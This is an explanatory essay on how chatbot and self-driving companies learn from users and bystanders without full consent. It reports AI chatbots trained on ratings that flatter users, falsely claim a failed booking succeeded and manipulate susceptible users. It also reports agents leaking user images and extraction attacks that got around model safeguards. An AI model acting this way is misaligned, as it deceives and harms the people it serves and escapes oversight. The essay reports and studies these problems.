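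A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 1 on the main signal and 0.2 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings have 10% of the weight, the frank answer wins 0.92 to 0.63. If they have half, the flattering answer wins 0.75 to 0.60, and training pushes the model toward flattery. The flattering answer wins whenever ratings have more than about 36% of the weight.

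OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The model generally did well on automated evaluations. OpenAI's researchers were already studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but none of the evaluations that could affect a launch measured flattery. The company's safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users. Expert testers had previously discussed flattery as a risk of GPT-4o, but nobody explicitly flagged it this time, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the good A/B test results than to the testers' concerns, and later said this was the wrong decision.

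The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because OpenAI judged the results partly by thumbs ratings, which had helped push the model toward flattery. In its first explanation, which a user reposted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The update reached all users on April 25. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each chat. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had been urging people to act on impulse, and OpenAI's account includes no estimate of how many did. Because OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, it had not announced the update proactively, so a woman whose chatbot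 suddenly took her side against her brother would have had little reason to suspect that the software had changed.

OpenAI promised to test for flattery before each release, to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B results look good, and to describe the known limitations of small updates. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers, which is the only one of these measures that involves consent. The others would protect people whether or not they had consented, and they address the fault more directly.

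### Training on users who are easy to please

A harsher version of this experiment would be unethical to run on real people, so Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran it on simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process.

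In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Simulated users rated the chatbot poorly when it admitted the error. After training, the chatbot often said the booking had gone through, or tried to talk the user out of travelling. In another setting, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and rewarded encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage them, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

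Most real users would not reward such encouragement, so the researchers made only some of the simulated users susceptible. Even when just 2% were susceptible, the model learned to identify them from descriptions of their character, and it encouraged them while giving everyone else sensible advice.

The other 98% offer no protection because a chatbot can encourage only the susceptible users. Let g be the extra reward from encouraging a susceptible user and l the reward lost by encouraging anyone else. Encouraging everybody changes the average reward by 0.02g − 0.98l, which is an improvement only if g is more than 49 times l. Encouraging only the susceptible users always raises the average reward, by 0.02g. The danger therefore grows as a chatbot gets better at telling users apart, and a chatbot that remembers past conversations has more information for doing so.

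A model that causes this kind of harm could also pass an A/B test. Susceptible users would rate it higher and the others would notice no difference, so it would look slightly better overall. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not reveal the harm either. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently than before training.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed standard safety data into the training material, up to 75% of the total. This did little to stop the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the tests, which could mislead a developer. Using a second model to screen out harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. But in the booking setting, the trained model stopped lying and instead learned to steer people away from booking, which is harder to detect.

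The simulated users were crude, and the researchers acknowledge that one of their four settings was unrealistic. Companies also train on many signals besides ratings. The experiments therefore show what optimising for ratings can do when little else restrains it, and the GPT-4o episode suggests that companies can weaken those other restraints by accident.

### How far later work supports this

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) models mathematically how training increases flattery. This happens when flattering answers are more common among the highest-scoring answers than among all answers. If 3 of a model's 10 drafts flatter the user, but 2 of the 3 top-scoring drafts do, training will make flattery more common. If flattering drafts are no more common among the top-scoring drafts than among the rest, this mechanism does not increase flattery. A company can therefore use ratings safely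 if it makes sure its scoring does not favour flattery.

Removing ratings might not solve the problem. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research that found flattery in models trained only to predict text, before any preference training, although a later check of OpenAI's models at that stage did not find it. It also cites a comparison of 11 language models, which affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48% of cases. Such chatbots could tell both the woman and her brother that each of them was right.

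Developers have seen similar problems in real products. *CharacterFlywheel*, which describes Meta's work on chatbot characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, reports that users often give a thumbs-up to a final answer but not to a clarifying question. A model trained directly on those ratings would learn to stop asking. Meta also found that one version scored unusually well with its reward model but did worse with users, so the company limited how far training could raise that score.

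These limits show that a careful company can notice when its scoring goes wrong. But Meta's main measure of success was engagement, or how many people used the characters and how much they used them. It typically tested each new version for a week on 10% of traffic, while another 10% received the old version. A version that made lonely people more dependent could easily pass such a test.

### What real conversations show

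In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), several of them at Anthropic, used Claude to classify 1.5 million real conversations from one week in December 2025, so that nobody had to read the chats. They looked for conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take important decisions out of their hands.

The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. There were signs that someone had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and that someone had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some people sent messages that Claude wrote for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

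The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of these problems, compared with under 1% of those on software development. A separate Anthropic study, which Willison quoted in May 2026, found flattery in 25% of conversations on relationships and 38% of those on spirituality. The woman's request for help with a difficult family letter is therefore in one of the riskier categories.

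Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that real users had rated. Conversations with at least moderate potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. Williams and colleagues had found that the same pattern made simulated users dangerous to train on. The finding from real users does not prove that training on ratings caused the harm, because people choose which conversations to rate, the classifiers make mistakes, and some of these users may have wanted somebody to decide for them.

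### Fifty-three images

One risk is that users' data will be exposed. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, had posted images from ChatGPT users on outside image-hosting sites. It had found 53 cases. The links were not publicly listed, and the hosting companies had removed most of the images, but a few were still online.

Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, reports that the images were eligible for training because the users had not opted out. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) describes them as users who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. Mills's description is the accurate one under an opt-out system. Few people know about the setting, so some of the 53 cases probably involve people who never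 made a choice about training.

Before OpenAI trains on consumer data, it removes account details and then uses a program called Privacy Filter to strip out names, contact details and account numbers. *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI therefore cannot link the leaked images to anyone's account. The company said of the incident, "This is not an appropriate use of this data". It also said the leaks happened before it added new safeguards over the summer.

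OpenAI would not tell Reuters whether the images showed real people or when its agents had posted them, according to *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Three people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that data may still contain personal details after filtering. For example, a face, a house number or a child's school uniform in a photograph can identify someone even if the file carries no name.

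The filter protected the owners from OpenAI's staff and from anyone who found the images without recognising them, but it also prevented OpenAI from warning the owners. If a woman had uploaded a photo of her mother's bruised arm to ask whether it needed a doctor, OpenAI could not have told her whether the photo was among the 53, and her mother would have been even less likely to find out.

Medical researchers often replace participants' names with codes and store the key separately, so that somebody can contact a participant in an emergency. The key is a privacy risk, since a thief who took both the key and the coded records could identify everyone. A company could reduce that risk by having an independent body hold the key and release a name only after a leak. The company could also let users check whether one of their pictures matches a leaked file, without publishing the files.

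### Can a model repeat what a user wrote?

Data can leak from a model as well as from stored files, because models sometimes reproduce their training data. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) showed this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. They generated a large amount of text with the model, selected 1,800 passages that seemed memorized, and confirmed that 604 matched the training data word for word. Some contained people's names, phone numbers and email addresses, and some appeared in only one training document.

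Models can still reproduce their training data after safety training. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, recovered more than 10,000 training passages from ChatGPT for about $200. In January 2026, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues reported in *Extracting books from production language models* that they had recovered about 96% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, after getting around its safeguards.

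A famous novel is much easier to recover than a chat because it appears in many copies and quotations. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models generate a passage that occurs ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurs once. The woman's letter probably occurs once, and an outsider would have to know roughly what to look for to recover it.

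The risk also depends on how the model is trained. Developers often train a chatbot to predict only the answer, using the user's message as context. In Meta's method, the model learns from newly written answers to a user's message. The user's own words then enter training less directly, although a good answer may repeat them ("I'm sorry to hear about your mother's fall"). This protects users only partly. Barbero and colleagues (2025) found in *Extracting alignment data in open models* that models also reproduce data from the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning, where companies are most likely to use chats.

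The clearest case of a chatbot revealing users' private messages involved Lee Luda, a simpler system from the South Korean company Scatter Lab that chose its replies from a store of real messages. The company had collected some 9.4 billion messages from about 600,000 users of its other apps, which analysed people's conversations with partners and friends. Soon after Lee Luda became popular in early 2021, people noticed names and addresses in its replies. Scatter Lab argued that users had consented by logging in to apps whose privacy policies mentioned developing new services, but South Korea's privacy regulator held that this was not enough for people to expect such a use, and fined the company.

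### Why deleting a chat does not undo training

When a user deletes a chat, the company can erase its stored copy, but this does not change a model already trained on the chat. Each training example changes a very large number of weights by tiny amounts, later examples change the same weights again, and nobody records which part of each weight came from that user.

The only certain way to undo a chat's effect on a model is to remove the chat from the training data and retrain the model, which is far too expensive to do for each request. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) proposed a cheaper method in *Machine Unlearning*. Developers split the data into, say, 20 parts, train a separate model on each and combine the models' answers. If one person withdraws, the developers retrain only the model trained on her data, at about 5% of the full cost.

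The saving disappears when many people withdraw. If 100 requests are spread at random over 20 parts, the chance that any given part has no requests is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%, so the company would almost certainly have to retrain nearly everything. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could receive 100 requests in a few minutes. Twenty small models would also perform worse than one large one.

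Other unlearning methods adjust the finished model so that it stops producing the unwanted material. They need little enough computation to use on large models, but it is hard to prove that they have removed anything. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that after unlearning, models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. When the researchers stored the weights at lower precision, a common way to reduce the computing resources a model needs, the figure rose to 83%, because much of the knowledge had been hidden rather than erased.

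In 2026 unlearning can help stop a model from repeating a particular phone number, but it cannot give users a reliable way to withdraw. Companies offer something closer to suppression. OpenAI's *Privacy Designed With Intelligence* says that people can ask the company to remove verifiable personal data from its models' outputs, which is not the same as removing it from the models.

| What the company has | Whether the user can take it back |
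|---|---|
| The stored chat | Usually, by deleting it, unless the company must keep it for legal or safety reasons |
| A copy in a training set | Only if the company can still tell that it is hers |
| Her rating, once a reward model has learned from it | Not without retraining |
| The chat's influence on a released model | Not without retraining |
| A copy that has leaked to another site | Only if someone finds it and the site cooperates |

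The second row shows a conflict between anonymity and withdrawal. OpenAI says that it deletes a chat within 30 days of a user's request unless, among other exceptions, it has already separated the chat from her account. Separating the chat from her account protects her privacy, but it also means that nobody can find her data if she later asks to withdraw it.

Clinical trial participants do not have a complete right to erase their data either. If a patient leaves a drug trial, the FDA expects the researchers to keep the data they have already collected, because losing the records of people who did badly could make the results misleading. Under European law, withdrawing consent does not make earlier use of the data unlawful. A chatbot company can fairly say that it, too, only has to stop using a person's data from then on. But a trial's consent form should explain this to patients before they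 join, while many of the British chatbot users surveyed by Malki and colleagues believed that opting out would remove their data from a model.

Even without solving the technical problem, a company could drop deleted chats from the next training run, as Anthropic says it does, and retire older models on a published schedule. Models change quickly. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o between May 2024 and April 2025. A chat's influence may still outlast the model trained on it, because developers often build a new version on an old one or train it on the old one's answers.

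Because removal is so difficult, regulators have more reason to act before training begins. Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced on December 4 (*DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools*, 2026) that several companies had planned to train on private messages their agents could reach through users' email and messaging accounts, but have now promised not to. The regulator regards such training as a breach of the GDPR, partly because the people who wrote to the user are unlikely to know that an agent is reading their messages. None of those people could have opted out, and unlearning could not have given them a reliable remedy.

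### When a court or a buyer decides

Even the stored copy of a chat may be kept after a user deletes it. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI over its use of their articles, and they worried that people who had used ChatGPT to get around paywalls would delete the evidence. On May 13, 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had erased and Temporary Chats, which OpenAI normally deletes within 30 days.

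OpenAI objected, but the district judge upheld the order in June. The duty to keep new chats ended on September 26, 2025, after more than four months. ChatGPT Enterprise customers were exempt, which again gave businesses better protection than individuals. In a separate ruling, Wang told OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld that decision in January 2026. The court had refused to let an individual user intervene in the case, so the people who wrote the chats had no say.

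The order did not allow OpenAI to train on the preserved chats. Courts also have good reasons to protect evidence, since the publishers' claim would be hard to test if OpenAI could delete the relevant records. But OpenAI's promise to delete chats had always depended on the law, and few users would have guessed that a dispute over newspaper articles could affect whether their deleted medical questions still existed.

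A company's collapse can have more lasting effects. Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026. Phillips, a technology law scholar at the University of Leicester, warned in *The Ticker Tape* that a buyer might acquire a vast collection of intimate conversations, some of them from very young users. She calls such companion services a form of experimentation on people without their consent, and notes that Kentucky's attorney general made a similar allegation in a lawsuit against Character.AI.

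In November, 42 state attorneys general objected to the sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot. The auction went ahead, and the company announced a winning bid of more than $32 million in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026). The sale still needs the court's approval. User data will move to the buyer with the platform, except for the accounts and data of users under 18.

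American bankruptcy law offers some protection. If a bankrupt company's privacy policy forbids it to transfer personal information, the company generally cannot sell that information in breach of the policy unless the court appoints a privacy ombudsman for advice and then approves the sale. But many policies already say that data may pass to a buyer, so users have accepted the transfer in terms most of them never read. An adult who told a Character.AI character about a suicide attempt in 2024 may have trusted that company, or at least the character, and she will now have to decide whether to trust a different owner.

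The genetic testing company 23andMe went through a similar process in 2025. After it filed for bankruptcy, about 1.9 million customers (around 15%) asked it to delete their genetic data. That is about twice the share of British chatbot users in Malki and colleagues' survey who had opted out of training. Genetic data may worry people more than chats do, but 23andMe's customers also learned from the publicity that they had a decision to make, and could use the company's deletion option to act on it.

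### Are the risks minimal?

If ChatGPT has about a billion users, the 53 known cases amount to about 1 in 19 million users. Even if the true number were a thousand times higher, each user's risk would be about 1 in 19,000, which is probably smaller than the chance that someone will break into her email. For one adult's ordinary chats, the risk from training use therefore looks minimal by the standard that review boards apply.

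That estimate includes only the harm that OpenAI has found and disclosed, and the company expects its review to take months. It is also a poor guide to the risk for someone whose chat is unusually sensitive. A leaked holiday photo and a leaked photo of an injury each count as one case, but the second could put someone in danger from a violent partner. A review board would ask about the worst plausible outcome as well as the average one.

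Harm through the model is more common. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort someone's beliefs. Training on users' ratings could account for only part of these, and nobody has measured how much. If such training raised the rate by a tenth, it would add about 7,600 of these conversations a day, or 2.8 million a year. If they were spread evenly, someone who had one conversation a day would face an extra risk of about 2.8% a year of having one of them.

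Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about 1 conversation in 300, and distortion was more common in those conversations. Most users may therefore face almost no added risk, while a small group faces a substantial one.

Opting out of training does not protect the people in that group. A woman in crisis who opts out keeps her words private, but she still talks to a model shaped by other people's ratings, so its advice is no safer. Only the company can reduce that risk, for example by keeping ratings from such conversations out of training and having clinicians judge the answers instead. By Sharma and colleagues' estimate, this would affect about 0.3% of conversations, but to find them the company would have to scan everyone's chats for signs of distress.

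## Vehicle tests on public roads and the people who never agreed to them

People can decline to use a chatbot, but anyone who walks to work shares the road with whatever driving software companies are testing there. Carmakers learn from their customers much as chatbot companies do, except that the carmakers' mistakes can kill people who never used the product. Tesla, one of the leading American developers, sells cars and lets owners use software that it is still improving. Waymo, another leading developer, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, owns its cars and sells rides in them.

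### How a fleet trains its software

Shadow mode is the gentlest method. A person drives while the new software receives the car's camera images and decides what it would do. The car records those decisions but doesn't act on them. Suppose the software predicts that a van in the next lane will stay there, and two seconds later the van cuts in. The car saves a short clip, and what the van did serves as the correct answer. Engineers add the clip to the training set, train a better version and run it in shadow mode again.

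Most driving is uneventful, so cars save clips only when something sets off a trigger, such as hard braking or a disagreement between the software and the driver. In 2021 Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI work, described a project that used 221 triggers and seven rounds of shadow mode to gather a million clips of about ten seconds each.

Shadow mode cannot show what would happen if the software were in control. If the software would have braked for no reason but the driver kept going, nobody learns whether the car behind would have stopped in time. At some point a company has to let the software drive, and Tesla does this in its customers' cars. Its Full Self-Driving system (FSD) steers, brakes and changes lanes while the owner watches and takes over when necessary, and a clip of the takeover can be used for training.

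A Reuters investigation, republished by Carrier Management (2026), describes hundreds of workers in a Utah office who label video from cars using FSD. Another group in California, nicknamed the "trauma team", reviewed near-misses with pedestrians. Two former employees saw clips in which drivers took over at the last second because FSD failed to recognise people in crosswalks. Those pedestrians helped to train the software and may never have known how close the car came.

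In each new city, Waymo first has trained employees map the area and supervise the software from behind the wheel. It later removes the driver and begins to carry passengers. By May 2026 it had driverless cars in 11 American metropolitan areas. Remote workers can send guidance to a car when its software cannot confidently interpret a scene. Tesla has moved toward the same kind of service. It started in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with human monitors in the front passenger seat, and in September 2026 it began carrying passengers there in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals.

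### What owners and passengers accept

Tesla tells owners that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. It warned early testers more bluntly that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". The owner accepts the duty to prevent that, and Tesla has often cited its disclaimers in lawsuits over serious crashes.

Tesla's other messages weaken this consent. Chief executive Elon Musk told shareholders in November 2025 that the company almost felt comfortable letting people text while using FSD, although its website still required them to supervise. Other executives said FSD was ten times safer than a human driver. An owner who believed these claims would have agreed to supervise without understanding how much depended on it, which falls short of the substantial understanding Faden and Beauchamp require.

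Tesla also asks owners for permission before it collects camera clips for training, and they can withdraw it on the car's touchscreen. A cabin camera checks whether the driver is watching the road, and its video stays in the car unless the owner has agreed to share data. The 2021 terms for FSD testers went further, letting Tesla collect outside and cabin footage, linked to the specific car, after a crash or other serious safety event. A passenger would appear in the same footage without having seen the terms.

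With Waymo too, only the person who books the ride agrees to any terms, which they accept in the app. Cameras record inside the car for safety and to find lost property, and microphones are off unless the passenger is talking to support staff. In 2025 a researcher found an unreleased page in the app about using cabin footage to train AI, with an opt-out. Waymo said the page was placeholder text.

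In *Tesla workers shared sensitive images recorded by customer cars*, Stecklow, Cunningham and Jin (2023) reported for Reuters that groups of employees had shared customers' recordings on an internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022, a practice nine former employees described. Some clips showed the insides of garages, and one showed a naked man approaching a car. Tesla had promised that recordings were anonymous, but seven of the former employees said their software could show where a recording was made, which might reveal where an owner lived.

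One of the clips showed a Tesla hitting a child on a bicycle. The car's owner had at least some agreement with Tesla about data, but the child had none. A day after the report, a Tesla owner filed a proposed class action over alleged privacy violations (Mollman, 2023). US senators Markey and Blumenthal (2023) asked Tesla whether its executives had known about the practice and what they had done to stop it.

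### Elaine Herzberg

For people outside the car, being hit is a more serious risk than losing privacy. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates crashes but cannot issue rules, explained what went wrong in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

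The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was about 360 feet away. An alert driver could have stopped in roughly half that distance. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and discarded the record of her movements each time, so it could not predict her path. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. When it finally detected an emergency, a feature meant to prevent false alarms delayed its response by one second. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the test system was driving.

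Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to make up for these faults, but she was streaming a television programme on her phone and had spent about a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. Uber could have reviewed recordings of its operators but rarely did. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash.

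Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The operator had accepted some risk by taking the job, but Herzberg had never agreed to be part of a test that depended on an employee nobody was checking.

Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have recognised Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. Better software could have handled the situation that killed her. Uber could have staged a person crossing mid-block on a closed track before it tried the software on Tempe's streets.

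### What Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. It then misjudged the kind of collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

The next day, Cruise staff met officials and tried to show them video of the whole event. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that poor internet connections probably interrupted the video in some meetings, and that the staff, who knew about the dragging, did not mention it and relied on the video to show it. Cruise also gave journalists an account that left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it learned of the manoeuvre from another agency, and suspended Cruise's driverless permits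 on October 24.

In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to settle with the federal auto safety regulator over incomplete crash reports, and $500,000 over a false report meant to influence a federal investigation. That December, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis. The penalties were small for a company that had spent billions, and losing its permits did far more damage. Officials could withdraw the permits because another agency had seen the footage and knew what had happened. Otherwise, they might have accepted Cruise's account.

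### The Benavides verdict

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, an older driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside a parked car. The crash killed her and severely injured him. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which Tesla says overrode the system.

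In August 2025 a jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million of the $129 million in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group that supports Tesla. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that a company should not be punished when the jury mostly blamed the driver. Florida's attorney general has also filed a brief. A bill to limit manufacturers' liability, which relied on some of the same arguments,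 died in the state legislature in March, Electrek reports.

The strongest reason to hold Tesla partly responsible is that it influenced how drivers behaved. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 video in which Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Tesla had staged the video. McGee may have ignored a warning he had accepted, but Benavides Leon and Angulo depended on his taking it seriously, and they could not have known what he had read or believed.

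Bystanders have one legal advantage over customers. Tesla's purchase agreements generally require private arbitration, but someone who never signed one can take the company before a jury. Buyers have had less success. According to Law360's *Transpo Tracker*, another federal appeals court has undone a class action by owners who said Tesla misled them about self-driving.

### Open investigations

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates car safety and can order recalls. Its investigations usually begin with a preliminary evaluation and may proceed to an engineering analysis, the last step before it seeks a recall. An inquiry into how FSD performs in fog, sun glare and other poor visibility reached the engineering analysis stage in 2026. NHTSA lists nine crashes in the inquiry, one of them fatal, and Electrek reports that it covers 3.2 million cars.

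In October 2025, NHTSA opened a second inquiry, into FSD running red lights and turning into oncoming traffic. When it began, the inquiry covered 2.88 million cars, 58 reports, 14 crashes and 23 injured people, according to the Chinese news site Sina (2026). NHTSA is also examining why Tesla reported some crashes months late, as it told the company that month (NHTSA, 2025).

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the day after the Cybercab began commercial service, NHTSA asked Tesla how it had decided that a car without a steering wheel met standards written for cars that have one. According to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026), Tesla says the Cybercab complies and so doesn't need an exemption, which would limit how many it could build. In October NHTSA began to consider a petition claiming that Tesla's robotaxis speed through school zones. Lambert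 (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, reports four incidents and no crashes, and says a decision is due around January 21, 2027.

Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 after several of its cars passed stopped school buses in Austin. A month later, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether the bus had its signals on. The worker answered no, and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five human drivers also passed the bus, but with the Waymo car, the children's safety depended on a worker more than a thousand miles away.

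That same month a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to CBT News, Waymo said the car had braked from 17 to 6 miles an hour, and that in a simulation an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. NHTSA and the NTSB opened investigations. Waymo issued further recalls in May and July 2026 because its cars might drive into flooded lanes or through freeway construction zones (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026; NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026).

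### What a fair comparison needs

If these cars are safer than the drivers they replace, they may reduce a pedestrian's risk even while companies are still testing them. Crash counts cannot settle this because they show neither the crash rate nor who was at fault. Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) gives the number of crashes but not the miles needed to calculate a rate. A crash in Miami Beach counts as a Waymo crash with a serious injury even though, according to a federal report copied by the archive The Machine Record, a human driver hit the cyclist and the bicycle then slid into a Waymo car that had already stopped.

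A fair comparison should at least use crashes of the same severity. Tesla claimed that its cars using FSD or Autopilot went ten times as far between crashes as the average car, but it compared its own airbag crashes with national crashes in which a vehicle was towed, which are often milder. A University of Michigan researcher compared airbag crashes for both groups and found that the Teslas went about three times as far.

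Even that figure makes FSD look safer than it is. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American car 12.8, and newer cars of every make have better safety features. Tesla also counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of it, whereas NHTSA requires reports of crashes up to 30 seconds after a driver switches such a system off. Dangerous driving by the software can make the driver switch it off moments before a collision, as senators noted in a letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). In very severe crashes, the car may be unable to send Tesla any data.

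A fair comparison must also match the types of road. Suppose, hypothetically, that human drivers and FSD both crash once per million miles on highways and four times per million on city streets. If people drive 40% of their ordinary miles on highways, they crash 2.8 times per million miles. If 80% of FSD miles are on highways, its rate is 1.6. FSD would appear 43% safer even though it prevented no crashes.

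Crash rates from supervised driving measure the software and the driver together. If the software makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and the driver catches all but one in a thousand, the pair crashes once in a million miles. Without the driver, the same software would crash every 1,000 miles. Tesla's supervised record therefore cannot show that its robotaxis are safe.

Waymo's method avoids most of these errors because it compares driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities and adjusts for the types of road. In a peer-reviewed 2025 study of 56.7 million driverless miles, its researchers found 85% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers would have had, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The pedestrian figure matters most here, because a robotaxi could protect its passengers while making the street more dangerous for everyone else. The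 researchers work for Waymo, but the company publishes the data behind its results.

Death rates take longer to measure. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. Regulators cannot make these comparisons for most companies, because NHTSA does not require them to report miles driven. Tesla also redacts the details of its crashes, and no company has to report near-misses. The senators asked the agency to require all of this information.

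### Permits, crash reports, trained drivers and hearings

Companies cannot ask every pedestrian for consent, so governments use other safeguards. Officials decide in advance whether to permit a test, then use crash reports to help decide whether it should continue. Trained test drivers reduce the danger during the test, and hearings let local people speak. Some places use more of these safeguards than others.

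| | California | Arizona | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company tests with a trained driver | Permit, driver training and $5 million in insurance | No special permit | Permit, usually for designated roads |
| Driverless tests | Separate permit | Company certifies that the car meets the state's conditions | Separate approval |
| Customers try unfinished driver assistance | No testing permit | No testing permit | Carmakers told in 2025 to stop |

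California's rules ended Cruise's driverless service, but they cover only automated driving, and Tesla classifies FSD as driver assistance because the owner remains responsible. Waymo therefore has to train its test drivers, while a Tesla owner can use software with known faults on the same streets without any training. In 2021 Tesla selected some testers by scoring their driving, but by the end of 2022 almost any North American buyer could join.

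Arizona chose to attract companies testing self-driving cars. In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars because the company would not apply for a permit. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, whose governor welcomed them with "open arms and wide open roads". Fifteen months later, one of them struck and killed Herzberg. The NTSB then urged Arizona to require companies to explain in an application how they would manage the risks of testing, and to have experts review the applications. It also asked NHTSA to make companies submit safety assessments before testing. NHTSA acknowledged the request in its reply (NHTSA, 2020) but kept the assessments voluntary. Since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes, but they file these reports only after someone may already have been hurt.

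China closed the gap that California left. In March 2025 three students died in a Xiaomi car that had been using driver assistance shortly before it crashed. The next month the industry ministry told carmakers to test such systems properly before release, stop trying unfinished versions on customers and stop advertising them as autonomous driving. It also required approval for certain software updates. These restrictions protect bystanders from a company's experiments, but not from a driver like McGee, who could just as easily fail to supervise a finished system.

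Public hearings have let people comment but given them little power over the outcome. In August 2023 California's utilities commission heard hours of comments on whether Cruise and Waymo could charge for rides at all hours throughout San Francisco. The city's fire department objected that the cars had got in the way of emergency crews. The commission approved the expansion three to one. Within two months, a Cruise car had dragged a woman along a city street.

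### Safer roads later, risk now

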